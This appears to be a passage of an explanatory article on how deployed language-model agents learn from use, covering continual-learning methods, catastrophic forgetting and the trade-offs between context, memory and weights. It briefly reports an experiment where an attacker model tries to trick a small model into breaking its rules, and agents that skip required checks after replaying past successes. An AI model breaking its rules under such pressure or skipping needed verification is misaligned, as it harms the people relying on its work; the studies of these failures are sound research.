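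The argument works best where users can see the damage. A programmer can run the code and find that it fails, but a bank's customer can't check the card system. Users may even prefer the behaviour that harms them, as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. Cursor's example with the questions only partly supports the argument, since Cursor's staff credit monitoring, not complaints, with the discovery in their post. By the time someone files a bug report, some users have already received the bad answers.

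### Learning from single attempts

Cursor has so many logs that it can use them briefly and then discard them. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to learn from far fewer interactions by using each one several times. The system has an ordinary chat interface, so a company can connect an existing agent to it with one line of code.

CLaaS leaves the original weights alone and trains a LoRA adapter. For a grid of original weights W, the model uses

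W + cBA,

where A and B are two much smaller grids and c is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With the adapter size in this study, A and B together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. That makes training and distribution cheaper, and an operator can remove the adapter to get the original model back. Composer's training, by contrast, updates all the weights.

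Each attempt is stored with its reward in a replay buffer, which holds up to 512 recent attempts. Once the buffer holds at least 32, the training program repeatedly draws 32 at random and uses them to update the adapter, which the live model then loads. The program deletes each attempt after a fixed number of updates. Training ran on one graphics processor while another served the model, so the model could keep answering during training.

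Reused attempts are no longer fully on-policy. CLaaS compensates by weighting each example by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when the model produced it. If the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, the example counts 1.2 times as much. In two of the three training methods, a good response stops changing the weights once its ratio exceeds 1.2, which limits the over-correction that old logs cause.

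The researchers tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small model that had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had up to three tries in each scenario and learned from its successes. A program checked every response exactly. Without training, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of the time. The next table shows how often it resisted after 100 scenarios, depending on how many updates each attempt remained available for. REINFORCE++ uses only the pass or fail verdict. SDPO is a form of self-distillation that also uses written feedback, like the hindsight method that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to customers' follow-up messages.

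| Updates before deletion | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | collapsed | 75.2% |

Reusing data helped until the data became too old for the method. REINFORCE++ learned most with 25 updates and broke down completely with 50. SDPO still worked with the older data, and it also did better than keeping the model's weights fixed and putting its past feedback in the context.

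The 75.2% includes scenarios that the model had already practised on. On scenarios it hadn't yet reached, the SDPO model averaged 61.2% during training, still more than twice its starting level. But the task may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples. After each failure, the written feedback repeated that the message was an attack and that the model's instructions had absolute priority. A general habit of distrusting the user and following the rules would help in every scenario. The card rule is a single fact about one bank's systems, and the experiment doesn't show that 100 conversations could teach a model many facts like it. The bank would also lack a program that checks every answer correctly.

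### Training on support conversations

The software company Intercom trained a model, Apex 1.0, on its records of support work for use in Fin, its customer service agent. *Announcing Fin Apex* (March 2026) reported that the model already handled nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails. VentureBeat reports that Intercom started from an existing model with downloadable weights, which it declined to name, and used reinforcement learning based on whether real conversations had resolved the customer's problem.

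All the results are Intercom's own figures. The company told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 71.1%. It also claimed that Apex produced 65% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than Sonnet 4.6 and cost about a fifth as much as using the leading models directly. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the comparison is out of date.

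Intercom's announcement highlights a gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. That 7-point gain is much larger than the 2-point lead over the best rivals, but some of it probably came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model that Fin had relied on until recently. Intercom also charges $0.99 for each resolved conversation, which gives it a reason to count resolutions generously.

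Intercom reports on its current product page for Fin that Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. The new version combines new training data with a stronger starting model, and the figures don't separate their effects, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from learning from more support work. Another model, for requests with several steps, such as replacing a bank card, reportedly achieves 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5.

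Intercom removes identifying details from the conversations it trains on, and it excludes customers who have certain health-data agreements, whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia, or who opted out earlier. A European bank could therefore use Apex without contributing anything to it. Even a bank that did contribute couldn't expect a shared model to learn its card rule, because another bank's system may require the opposite. Training on many companies' conversations is better suited to skills they all need, such as asking the right question or recognising that a customer is still frustrated. An adapter for each bank could hold its own rules, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

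Fin planned to train its first custom models, which find and rank documents, on every successful resolution. The plan would exclude any request that only staff could complete, such as the card replacement.

### Periodic retraining and continuous updating

Apex and Composer both learn from use, but on different schedules. Intercom retrains Apex periodically. It collects conversations, trains a new model, tests it and releases it under a new version number, and the weights stay fixed between releases. Cursor's live loop for Composer is closer to continuous updating, although the weights still stay fixed for a few hours at a time.

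Cursor does both. In the slower loop that AI Engineer describes, engineers use complaints, ratings and A/B tests to find what the current model does badly, turn those weaknesses into new tests and practice tasks, and train the next model on them. Composer 2 appeared in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May. Grok 4.5, the first model that SpaceX's AI division trained with Cursor, followed in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*).

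The slower loop can use old feedback. An engineer can turn a three-month-old complaint into a practice task, and the new model can attempt that task many times, which produces fresh data. The complaint itself is poor data for a policy-gradient update because it concerns a model no longer in service. Periodic retraining also gives people time to examine a model before its release, whereas a five-hour cycle has to rely mainly on automatic tests. But if the bank changes a procedure the day after a release, the model's weights won't reflect the change until the next release.

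The live loop can't teach the agent the card rule if the agent never closes the old card first. The staff member's correction could supply the missing step, either as a fine-tuning example or as a practice task in the next round of retraining. Once the agent closes the old card first in even a small share of cases, the live loop can strengthen that behavior.

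## Why weight updates erase earlier knowledge, and what limits the loss

Retraining the bank's agent on the card rule risks catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve many tasks. Stored lessons can also interfere with each other, but the old lesson remains in storage, whereas training overwrites the old value of a weight.

### Two tasks and two weights

The problem appears even in a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂. Task A has the loss (w₁ − 1)², which is zero when w₁ is 1, whatever the value of w₂. Task B has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², which is zero when the two weights add up to 3. Suppose the model has learned A and has weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Its loss is then 0 on A and 4 on B.

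Now the developers train it on B alone. Both weights affect the sum equally, so every training step raises both by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the first step goes from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.4). Training ends at (2, 1), where the loss on B is 0 but the loss on A has risen to 1. If the developers instead hold w₁ at 1 and train only w₂, the model ends at (1, 2), which solves both tasks.

The better solution, (1, 2), is a distance of 2 from the start, while (2, 1) is only about 1.4 away. A smaller change to the weights can therefore do more damage to earlier knowledge than a larger one.

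Sometimes no weights solve both tasks. If B's loss were (w₁ − 3)², B would require w₁ to be 3 while A requires it to be 1, and a compromise at 2 would leave a loss of 1 on each. The model can also run out of free weights. If it had earlier learned a task C with the loss w₂², which requires w₂ to be 0, then moving to (1, 2) would solve A and B but raise C's loss to 4.

Two banks with opposite card rules create the first kind of conflict in a shared model, unless the context identifies the bank. If one bank reverses its own rule, the model should drop the old answer. But most of a bank's tasks don't contradict each other, and large models have billions of weights, so a solution like (1, 2) often exists, although it is difficult to get training to end there.

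### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, the training program then minimises (w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 3)². When w₁ rises above 1, the loss on A pushes it back down, and training ends at (1, 2).

Airbnb used a form of replay when it retrained its models on a mix of old and new annotations. Zhao and colleagues report that, compared with training on new annotations alone, the mix raised the precision of the top eight documents by 8% on historical data and by 4% on recent data. The gain on recent data is more surprising, because it means the old examples also helped with new cases. The company's explanation is that varied data keeps a model from fitting a small new batch too closely. Airbnb used equal parts old and new data for the model that writes answers, and one part old to two parts new for the model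 that ranks documents.

Replay requires keeping the old data. Chen and colleagues point out that this takes storage and that retaining raw records, which for a bank include customers' conversations, creates privacy problems. The amount of data to replay also grows as the model learns more. A bank that builds on another company's model doesn't have the original training data. It could have the model generate substitute examples before the update, but these would protect only the skills someone thought to include.

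### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation protects old tasks without keeping their data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which compares the method to a spring that ties each important weight to its old value. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the formula:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

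L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on the old task. λ sets the overall strength of the springs. Fᵢ measures how important weight i was to the old task. It comes from the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers. If a slight change to weight i would strongly affect those answers, Fᵢ is large and the spring is stiff.

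In the two-weight model, task A doesn't depend on w₂, so F₂ is 0 and w₂ can move freely. The spring on w₁ pulls it back to 1, and training ends at (1, 2). Equally stiff springs on both weights would do much worse. With λ = 4 and both values of F set to 1, training stops at (1.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 on A and still 1 on B. The method therefore depends on accurate estimates of each weight's importance.

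Those estimates take a lot of computation for a language model. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the computation needed to calculate F exactly grows with the number of possible outputs, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Sampling takes less computation, and 200 images gave a good enough estimate for the small image classifiers in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Developers also have to store an old value and an importance score for every weight, which means 16 billion extra numbers for a model with 8 billion weights.

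### Adapters and sparse updates

A developer can train a separate adapter for each task. Training one adapter then can't overwrite what another has learned, but the adapters can't share what they learn either, and the system needs a way to choose the right one for each request.

While an adapter is switched on, it can harm earlier tasks as much as any other update, because training fewer weights helps only if they are the right ones. For example, an adapter for the two-weight model might only be able to raise both weights by the same amount. It has one trainable number instead of two, but training still ends at (2, 1) and harms performance on task A.

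Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, try to pick the right ones automatically. They replace part of one layer of a model with a table of a million slots, each holding trainable weights. Every token reads only a tiny fraction of the slots. When the model has to learn something new, the training program scores each slot by how much the new text depends on it and how rarely other text does:

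score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads slot i. N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, 1,000 in this study, and nᵢ is how many of them read slot i. Suppose a slot receives 1% of the new batch's reads. If only 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches read it, its score is 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. If all 1,000 read it, its score is 0. The program updates only the top-scoring slots, to avoid changing slots that would affect everything else the model does.

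A model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating 500 slots at a time. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11%. Training all the weights of a comparable model lowered the score by 89%, and training a LoRA adapter lowered it by 71%. The sparse method used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), which helped somewhat, but it also forgot less than the other two when all three used the same one. Updating every slot the model had read while processing the new text still caused forgetting, so the scoring used to choose slots matters.

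The main drawback is that the model needs memory layers, which ordinary models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models and reports quick learning with little forgetting. Both studies mainly tested models on factual questions. A procedure such as replacing a card also involves deciding when to act, and it's unclear whether a few hundred slots can store that as well as they store a fact.

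### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning seems to limit forgetting without restricting which weights can move or pulling them back, as the methods so far do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, some with reinforcement learning and some with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their scores on older abilities barely changed. The fine-tuned models reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their older abilities.

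Their explanation relies on KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical, and it grows when P assigns high probability to answers that are unlikely under Q.

Suppose a bank's customer asks how to replace a card, and the model gives a correct short reply 40% of the time, a correct long reply 10% of the time and a wrong reply 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct replies equally removes the wrong one and keeps the ratio between the other two, which gives 80% and 20%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. If the bank instead fine-tunes the model on replies by staff who always write the long version, the model moves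 towards giving the long reply every time. Its replies are then also always correct, but the divergence is much larger, at log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under simplifying assumptions, training ends at the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point among those that always answer correctly.

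To test whether KL divergence drives forgetting, they took a much smaller network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes and retrained it to say whether a digit was even or odd, accepting any digit of the right kind as an answer. They then measured how much it had forgotten about clothes. Whichever training method they used, KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when the old model came first in the formula. With the new model first, as in the card example, it explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%, which fits the two-weight model. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

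The researchers then worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its original behaviour, and fine-tuned it on those. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can therefore avoid heavy forgetting, which happens when the examples pull the model towards one arbitrary set of correct answers among several.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a simple model that outputs a single token. Even when every example is correct, fitting the examples' style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows an exception in which fine-tuning can forget less than reinforcement learning, in a simplified setting where the starting model favours only one kind of answer. Reinforcement learning again forgets less when the model starts with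 several kinds of answer, which is probably closer to how language models behave.

### A harder test with changed facts

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a new policy document doesn't come with one. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tests several remedies on 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what a model already knows. The table shows how the remedies scored on Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights.

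| Training method | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| On the model's own paraphrases | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 |
| With a LoRA adapter | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary, with a lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

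Ordinary fine-tuning halved the mathematics score, although the training passages had nothing to do with mathematics. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model recovered little of the lost score. Having the model paraphrase the passages first, which makes the training text closer to on-policy data, didn't help much either.

A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, prevented most of the damage and lowered the score on new facts by less than 5 points. It requires no extra computation, so a bank should probably try it before anything more elaborate. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other remedies, because the researchers tuned the learning rate to limit forgetting only for the last two rows. The KL penalty and the adapter might also have done better with a learning rate tuned that way.

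In DiSC, the researchers' own method, a frozen copy of the model reads the first part of a passage and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained must match those predictions without seeing the first part, so it has to learn what that part contained. DiSC limits forgetting even though its training text comes from documents, so training on text the model generates itself (on-policy data) isn't the only way to do so.

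The results also cast doubt on KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. Across two models and two sets of documents, its correlation with the loss of instruction-following ability ranged from −0.55 to +0.51, and with the loss of mathematical ability from −0.40 to +0.54. Each correlation rests on a small sample, so these results don't refute the original finding. There may also be a real difference between the experiments, because when a model has to learn that a fact has changed, some of the divergence comes from learning the new fact and only the rest is unwanted drift.

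### Self-distillation and its limits

Often a bank has only a record of what an employee did, with no reward or document. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such demonstrations for on-policy training. The method resembles the hindsight method that learns from customers' follow-up messages, but the extra information is an expert's example.

For the damaged card, one copy of the model acts as the teacher and another as the student. The teacher receives the customer's request and a record of the employee closing the old card before ordering a new one. The student receives only the request and writes its own attempt. At each token of that attempt, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, and moves the student's towards the teacher's. The student can therefore learn a step it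 has never tried, which ordinary reinforcement learning can't do. If the student is about to order the new card without closing the old one, the teacher will give a higher probability to closing it, and the student shifts in that direction.

Putting a demonstration in the teacher's context makes it perform much better while keeping it fairly close to the original model. On a test of tool use, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them with a matching demonstration in its context. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. A model trained on three skills in turn by self-distillation kept the earlier skills while learning new ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

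The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its context. On chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model. It did 4 points better than fine-tuning with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-weight model. Students sometimes picked up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when they had been given no text.

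Later studies of related methods are less encouraging. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, the form of self-distillation that did best in the CLaaS experiment, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. The first stage raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. A version of SDPO whose teacher changed along with the student collapsed almost completely after the third stage. The GRPO model learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

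Wang and colleagues argue that on-policy data is not enough, because the training target also matters. A teacher that has seen a particular solution tends to assign higher probability to its wording and format, even when other answers are equally good, and SDPO trains the student toward that wording and format at every token. Averaging the trained weights with the old ones restored some of the lost performance. After training on mathematics, an equal average raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 58.7 to 62.3, close to the original 62.9, but lost part of the gain in mathematics.

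In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in models that reason at length before they answer. They trained five such models with teachers that had the full solution, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. The weakest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. With a larger teacher, its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher didn't have the solution, but fell to 35.0% when it did. A teacher that has the solution is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", so the students learned to reconsider less often.

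This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who improved a reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. But they measured the task they had trained on, and long reasoning may matter less for medical questions than for competition mathematics. A bank would have more reason to be careful with self-distillation if its agent has to think through complicated disputes than if it mostly follows short procedures.

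### Three failures that are not forgetting

A model can also learn a fact in a form it can't use. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. After training on the plain text of the articles, the model answered 9% of direct questions fully correctly and scored 7% on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raised both figures to 80%, and self-distillation raised them to 89% and 98%. The bank's agent might likewise recite the rule that the old card must be closed first but fail to use it when a customer asks why an order was rejected. More varied training examples should help with this, but replaying old data would not.

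Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model hallucinate more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many of the training questions had answers the model didn't already know. The model learned those answers slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about other facts. One explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm.

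The third failure is loss of plasticity, in which a network loses the ability to learn. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input always negative, its output and gradient are always zero. Training can't revive the unit, which is then called dead. Dohare and colleagues studied the problem in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, using image recognition and simulated robots. According to Amii, the Alberta institute where they worked, as many as 90% of a network's units can die over a long course of training. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives new random weights to some units that contribute little.

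Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the paper, believes catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The paper's experiments don't establish this, because they show that a network can keep learning new tasks, not that it remembers old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with a modern language model. Sutton has an interest in the claim, having just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. He may still be right, since a method that can identify useless units could in principle also protect the useful ones.

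### Models that learn as they read

Some researchers want to build learning into the model's design instead of adding it afterwards. In test-time training, some of the model's weights change while it reads a long text, so the weights hold a compressed version of what it has read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) did this with a model of 3 billion weights. The model predicted long texts about as well as a standard model and ran faster on them, but it was much worse at finding one exact detail, and the card rule is such a detail. The weight changes last only for the current text. A bank would have to save them to carry anything over to the next customer, and would then face the same problem of forgetting.

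*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow parts change rarely and retain older knowledge. Their design, called Hope, did somewhat better than standard designs at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, in comparisons of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. These results are promising, but they don't show that a model can absorb months of a bank's corrections without losing its earlier skills.

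### Checks that reveal forgetting

A general-knowledge quiz is a poor test for forgetting. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, scores for knowledge and general reasoning often barely changed, while scores for instruction-following, mathematics and coding fell sharply. The largest losses were in skills the model had gained late in its original training. A bank's agent might still be able to explain what an overdraft is, but start ignoring an instruction to reply in the customer's language or sending badly formed commands to the card system.

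Wang and colleagues found that tasks very similar to or very different from the new one mostly improved after SDPO training, while moderately similar tasks lost the most. After training the agent on damaged cards, the bank should therefore test it on lost cards, mislaid cards and account closures. It should also check each score separately. In one of the researchers' runs, the average over ten tests rose from 61.6 to 64.3 even though the score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6 to 74.5.

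Tests for this loss should let the model reason for as long as it can in real use. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Kaur and colleagues' retrained models did as well as the originals or better, and the damage appeared only when they could reason for longer. A sudden drop in response length can be an early sign of damage. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on short medical answers, its responses shrank by nearly a third and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

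KL divergence on the new task is an easy extra check because it needs no old data, but given the mixed evidence it can't replace tests of the old skills. Those tests should include requests that the agent must refuse, since updates can weaken safety training too. The bank should compare each version with the original model as well as with the previous one. If each of twenty updates lowers the score by half a point, every comparison with the previous version will look like noise, even though the agent has lost ten points in all.

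## Choosing between context, external memory and weights

The bank can put the card rule in an external memory, in the model's weights, or in the agent's standing instructions, which enter the context of every conversation. Any of these might work for one short rule, but the differences between them grow as lessons accumulate.

### How the three places compare

| | Context | External memory | Weights |
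|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works at once | Works from the next conversation | Takes hours to months |
| Capacity | A fixed number of tokens | Almost unlimited, but the agent sees only what the search returns | No clear limit, but new training can erase old lessons |
| Running cost | Every token, in every conversation | A search and a few hundred tokens | No extra tokens, but each update needs training and tests |
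| Reach | The whole conversation | Cases that the search matches | Every request, including those where the lesson is wrong |
| Inspection | Staff can read it | Staff can read it | Staff can only test the model's behaviour |
| Deletion | Remove the text | Delete the entry and its copies | Retrain from an earlier version |

Suppose the bank has collected 5,000 lessons averaging 60 tokens each. Together they take up 5,000 × 60 = 300,000 tokens, which would fit in the million-token context of Claude Fable 5.1. If the agent instead retrieves the ten best matches, it adds only 600 tokens. At 10,000 conversations a day, including every lesson adds 3 billion tokens, while retrieving ten adds 6 million. The provider can reuse some of the computation when every conversation starts with the same text, but the gap remains large.

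The full list has the one advantage that the agent doesn't depend on a search to find the card rule. With retrieval, the agent never sees the rule if the search ranks it eleventh. It therefore makes sense to keep a few lessons in the standing instructions: those that apply to almost every conversation and those that would cause serious harm if missed.

Training the rule into the weights would save about 60 tokens in each conversation about a damaged card. That saving could hardly justify a round of training and tests, so training would have to improve performance to be worthwhile.

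### Replaying past attempts or training on them

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and UC San Diego, compares context and weights directly. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a Python library, managing files through everyday apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to a financial database. The tasks within a setting share its quirks, as card requests share the quirks of the bank's systems, so an agent that learns the quirks early should do better on later tasks.

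The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only those counted towards its score. It then learned from them, made one or two more rounds of attempts to gain experience, and moved on. Some of the 14 methods replayed past attempts and their results in the context, up to 75,776 tokens. Others trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO or SDPO, and the rest combined replay with training. The table shows success rates in percent, using the replay method with the best average, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones once it reached the token limit.

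| Method | Coding | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Replay | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Replay and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Replay and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Replay alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding GRPO raised the average by another 2.2 points, not much more than the standard errors of the two averages (1.0 and 1.3), and lowered the score on apps. SDPO didn't help here, although in the CLaaS experiment it beat keeping past feedback in the context.

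The study doesn't test an external memory, because the agent replayed whatever fitted instead of searching for relevant cases. Replay also uses up space quickly. In the coding setting, a version that kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, and dropped the oldest, had room for attempts at an average of only 6.4 of the 21 earlier tasks. The same space would hold about 1,260 written lessons of 60 tokens each.

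The streams were also short, with 21 to 44 tasks each, and training may catch up over longer ones. In the database setting, which had the most tasks, GRPO alone did about as well as replay. Adding GRPO to replay gained 6.4 points on 32 tasks from another coding project and 4.3 points on 64 tasks from another database, but the researchers ran those tests in only one task order. A larger model might also behave differently.

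Both replay and training also benefited from at least 32 attempts at every task, each graded by a program. The bank has only one attempt per customer and no reliable grade, so its agent would have fewer successes to replay and a much weaker signal to train on.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that agents spent less time exploring when they had past attempts in the context. In the apps setting, these agents soon almost stopped consulting the documentation, because the replayed attempts already showed which commands to use. In the last laboratory task of one stream, they succeeded in all 16 attempts and looked around the rooms about twice per attempt, compared with about five times for agents that had only trained.

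The same agents also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database setting, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In another task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the money from three of them. In one attempt with replay alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each person and finished immediately. In an attempt with GRPO added, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back all three requests before finishing. All 16 attempts with replay and GRPO passed, compared with 10 of 16 with replay alone.

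Adding GRPO brought back many of these checks while keeping the number of lookups low, probably because the reward depends on the current task, so training discourages a shortcut that worked before but fails now. But the researchers didn't test whether the extra checks caused the higher scores. In one database task, the agents that checked their query first failed just as often as those that didn't, because the grader expected the rows in a particular order.

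The bank's agent could develop the same habit. After reading ten successful replacements, it might close a customer's card without checking which of two cards is damaged. The bank can reduce this risk without training the model by changing the rule to require that the agent confirm the card's number and status before it runs close_card.

Changing the notes can also affect a trained model. After one stream of tasks in each setting, the researchers removed either the replayed attempts or the adapter from the agents that had used both. On coding tasks it had already practised, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the replayed attempts alone. On the apps tasks, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. A bank that trains its agent with notes in the context should therefore retest it after removing many of them.

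### New domains and changed facts

In the Apple study, each setting stayed the same throughout. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways an agent's work can change. The agent may have to learn a new domain, as when the bank starts selling insurance, or facts may change within a domain it already knows, as when a fee goes up. The study tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B: two rewrote the model's instructions, four trained its weights, and two stored compressed context or made temporary weight changes.

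For new domains, the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology, from 500 examples each. GEPA, which rewrites shared instructions, improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that GEPA learns fast and forgets fast. A form of self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three domains. An external memory with separate entries might have kept the finance lessons, but the study didn't include one.

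To study changing facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed and also tested it on facts that had not. At first, several methods seemed to damage the model's knowledge of the unchanged facts. With self-distillation, the score on those facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. But many of the changes in the data were only edits to formatting or lists. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the apparent damage disappeared.

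The cleaned test still shows how hard it is to train new facts into a model. The model barely learned them through ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation, while GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The test required the model to answer from memory, but a bank could have its model look up the current fee. The paper concludes that rewriting the instructions isn't enough in most situations and that models need "actual learning". That may be true of the methods it tested, but the results don't show whether retrieval would be enough.

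Weights may have an advantage when no single lesson contains the useful information. The researchers also asked the model to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains only a faint clue, so there is no rule to write down. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years to about 62%, while GRPO and the rewritten instructions did worse on those years. This evidence is weak because there were only 50 test reports per year. A bank could face a similar problem in judging which complaints are likely to escalate.

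Context can also help training start. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on three kinds of task in turn. In the second stage, on code, reinforcement learning alone stalled at 20.4%. Optimising the instructions once at the start of each stage raised this to 34.2%, and continuing to adapt them during training raised it to 40.6%. Better instructions probably helped the model succeed more often, which gave the training more successes to reward.

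Keeping every old lesson is not always the right aim. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that putting retention first can slow adaptation when the world keeps changing. If the bank reverses its card rule, editing a note is much easier than retraining the model.

### The dispute over weight updates

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has made a well-known argument that notes are not enough (Patel, 2025). In a June 2025 essay, Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play well after reading the notes. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for the podcast and found that models could pick up a writing style during a session but lost it afterwards. Summaries didn't solve this.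 For example, a coding agent would reverse an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

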